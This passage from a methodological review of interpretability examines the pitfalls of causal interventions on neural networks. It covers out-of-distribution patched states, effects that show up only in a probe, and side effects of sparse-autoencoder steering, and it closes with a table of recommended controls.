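In the first example, the network never produces the patched state (0, 1) on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patches often create such states. Suppose the normal states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. Patching coordinates one at a time is guaranteed to produce a normal state only if the normal states fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

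Grant and colleagues measured this effect for three methods: edits along a difference of averages, reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and a variant of DAS. With all three, the edited states differed from normal ones by more than normal states differ among themselves. The first test replicated the edits that Feng and Steinhardt used to swap binding IDs. A high success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the edited states are normal. As Grant and colleagues caution, this finding doesn't refute the binding results.

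The deviation is harmless if later layers ignore it. It matters if it activates a unit that is normally silent. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A. But it does so through a unit that computes

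max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

This is 0.5 for the edited state and 0 for all four normal states. The edit also works on the second B state, but through a unit that one of the normal A states also activates. So the same vector can work by a normal route for one input and an abnormal route for another.

Grant and colleagues propose moving an edited state to the nearest point between the normal states of the target class. In this example, the answer then no longer changes, and they take this as confirmation that the abnormal route caused the change. That inference is weak for the second B state, which used a normal unit. Both edited states move to the average of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't classify as A. An average of normal states isn't necessarily a normal state, so this control can reject valid edits.

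DAS can also be trained with a penalty for patched states that are far from the average of normal states with the intended variables. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought patched states closer to normal ones without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, training with only this penalty, without rewarding correct answers, reduced the deviation from 0.032 to 0.007, and the maps worked better on new classes. The penalty makes patched states less likely to activate silent units but can't rule it out.

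A simpler precaution is to measure how unusual each edited state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much normal states vary in each direction. By default, it flags states with a distance above 2. That threshold seems too low for states with many dimensions, because an ordinary state with 4,096 independent coordinates would have a distance of about 64. Researchers should base the threshold on the distances of unedited states of the same size.

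*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared edits at two token positions in Gemma 3. The edits moved the hidden states about equally far from normal at both positions but had very different effects on the model's expressed confidence, so abnormality alone can't explain the difference. The evidence that the edited states stayed within the normal range is less clear. Their cosine similarity with the originals was above 0.99, but about 95% of pairs of unedited states had a similarity above 0.997.

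### Patches scored by a probe

Sometimes a patch changes a probe's decision, but nobody has tested whether it also changes the model's answer. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) studied pairs of words with one of four relations: synonyms ("happy", "joyful"), antonyms ("happy", "sad"), a word and a more general one ("dog", "animal"), and a word and a more specific one ("dog", "beagle"). They put each pair into neutral sentences and trained linear probes to identify the relation. At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' accuracy was 98% for antonyms, 84% for more specific words, 75% for more general words and 74% for synonyms.

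For each relation, the researchers chose the sparse autoencoder features with the largest probe weights (256 in Llama). Inserting these features into unrelated word pairs increased the share that the probe assigned to the target relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. When the features were deleted from related pairs, the probe no longer assigned the correct relation to 24% to 62% of them. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect.

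These results are almost guaranteed because the edits change the features the probe weights most heavily. The random control shows that the selected features matter to the probe, but not that Llama uses them. Diera and Scherp acknowledge that they measured effects on the probe, and they make no causal claim about the model's next token.

The same caution applies to Diera and Scherp's comparison of more general and more specific words. Inserting features worked about equally well for the two relations, but deleting them had a weaker effect for general words (35%, compared with 41%). They suggest that the model encodes the relation to a general word redundantly, but the probe may equally be spreading its weight over many features. To test the model itself, they could ask Llama for a more general word and check whether deleting the features makes it fail.

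### Separate features with overlapping effects

An edit that changes the intended concept may also change others. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, trained sparse autoencoders on sentences whose voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area were known. Each of these concepts was spread over many features, but most features responded to only one concept, so by this measure the concepts looked well separated.

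Mueller and colleagues then steered Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B with the most influential feature for each concept, and measured the effects with probes on the final layer. Selectivity is the effect on the target concept divided by the summed effects on unrelated concepts. In the 2025 version of their paper, mean selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.33 when the concepts were almost uncorrelated in the training data. The combined side effects were therefore usually larger than the intended effect, though each unrelated concept could still have changed less than the target.

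Steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of 0.93 or higher. Effects can add up this way even when an edit isn't selective, meaning that it also changes features other than its target. Suppose one edit, meant to change sentiment, raises the score for positive sentiment by 2 and for past tense by 1, while another raises only past tense, by 2. Together they raise sentiment by 2 and past tense by 3, which is exactly the sum of their separate effects even though the first edit also changes tense.

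The test may overstate the side effects of a careful edit. Mueller and colleagues usually set a feature to five times its highest value in the training data, which could easily push the hidden state outside its normal range. They also steered one feature at a time, although a probe needed at least ten features to read a concept well. Like Diera and Scherp, they measured the effects with probes, but they used the final layer, which is closer to the model's output.

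### Controls for each problem

| Problem | Control | Reassuring result |
|---|---|---|
| The direction activates an unused route | Patch the whole component, and separately only the part that later layers read | Both patches still work |
| The search can force the answer | Repeat it on random weights, and test the trained map on new names or facts | It fails on random weights but works on new items |
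| The patched state is abnormal | Compare its distance from normal states with that of unedited states, and make an equally abnormal edit elsewhere | The distance is ordinary, and the other edit has little effect |
| Only a probe registers the change | Measure the model's answer | The answer changes as predicted |
| The edit changes other concepts | Measure unrelated answers at the same strength | They stay the same |
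| Any disturbance would change the answer | Use a placebo of equal size, such as the permuted marks in Kobrosly's grid task | The placebo doesn't produce the predicted answer |

*From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends replacing the proposed circuit with a simpler one and checking that the behaviour persists. This tests the explanation of what the circuit computes, whereas most of the controls in the table test where and how an edit works.

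No single control is enough. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on new names and templates, and it still shifted the model's preference, so they could not have detected the inactive route from that test alone. Patching the whole component can also give a false alarm if two parts of it normally cancel out. The residual stream is a safer place to patch a direction because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token passes through it. An edit there can still produce an abnormal state or change unrelated concepts.
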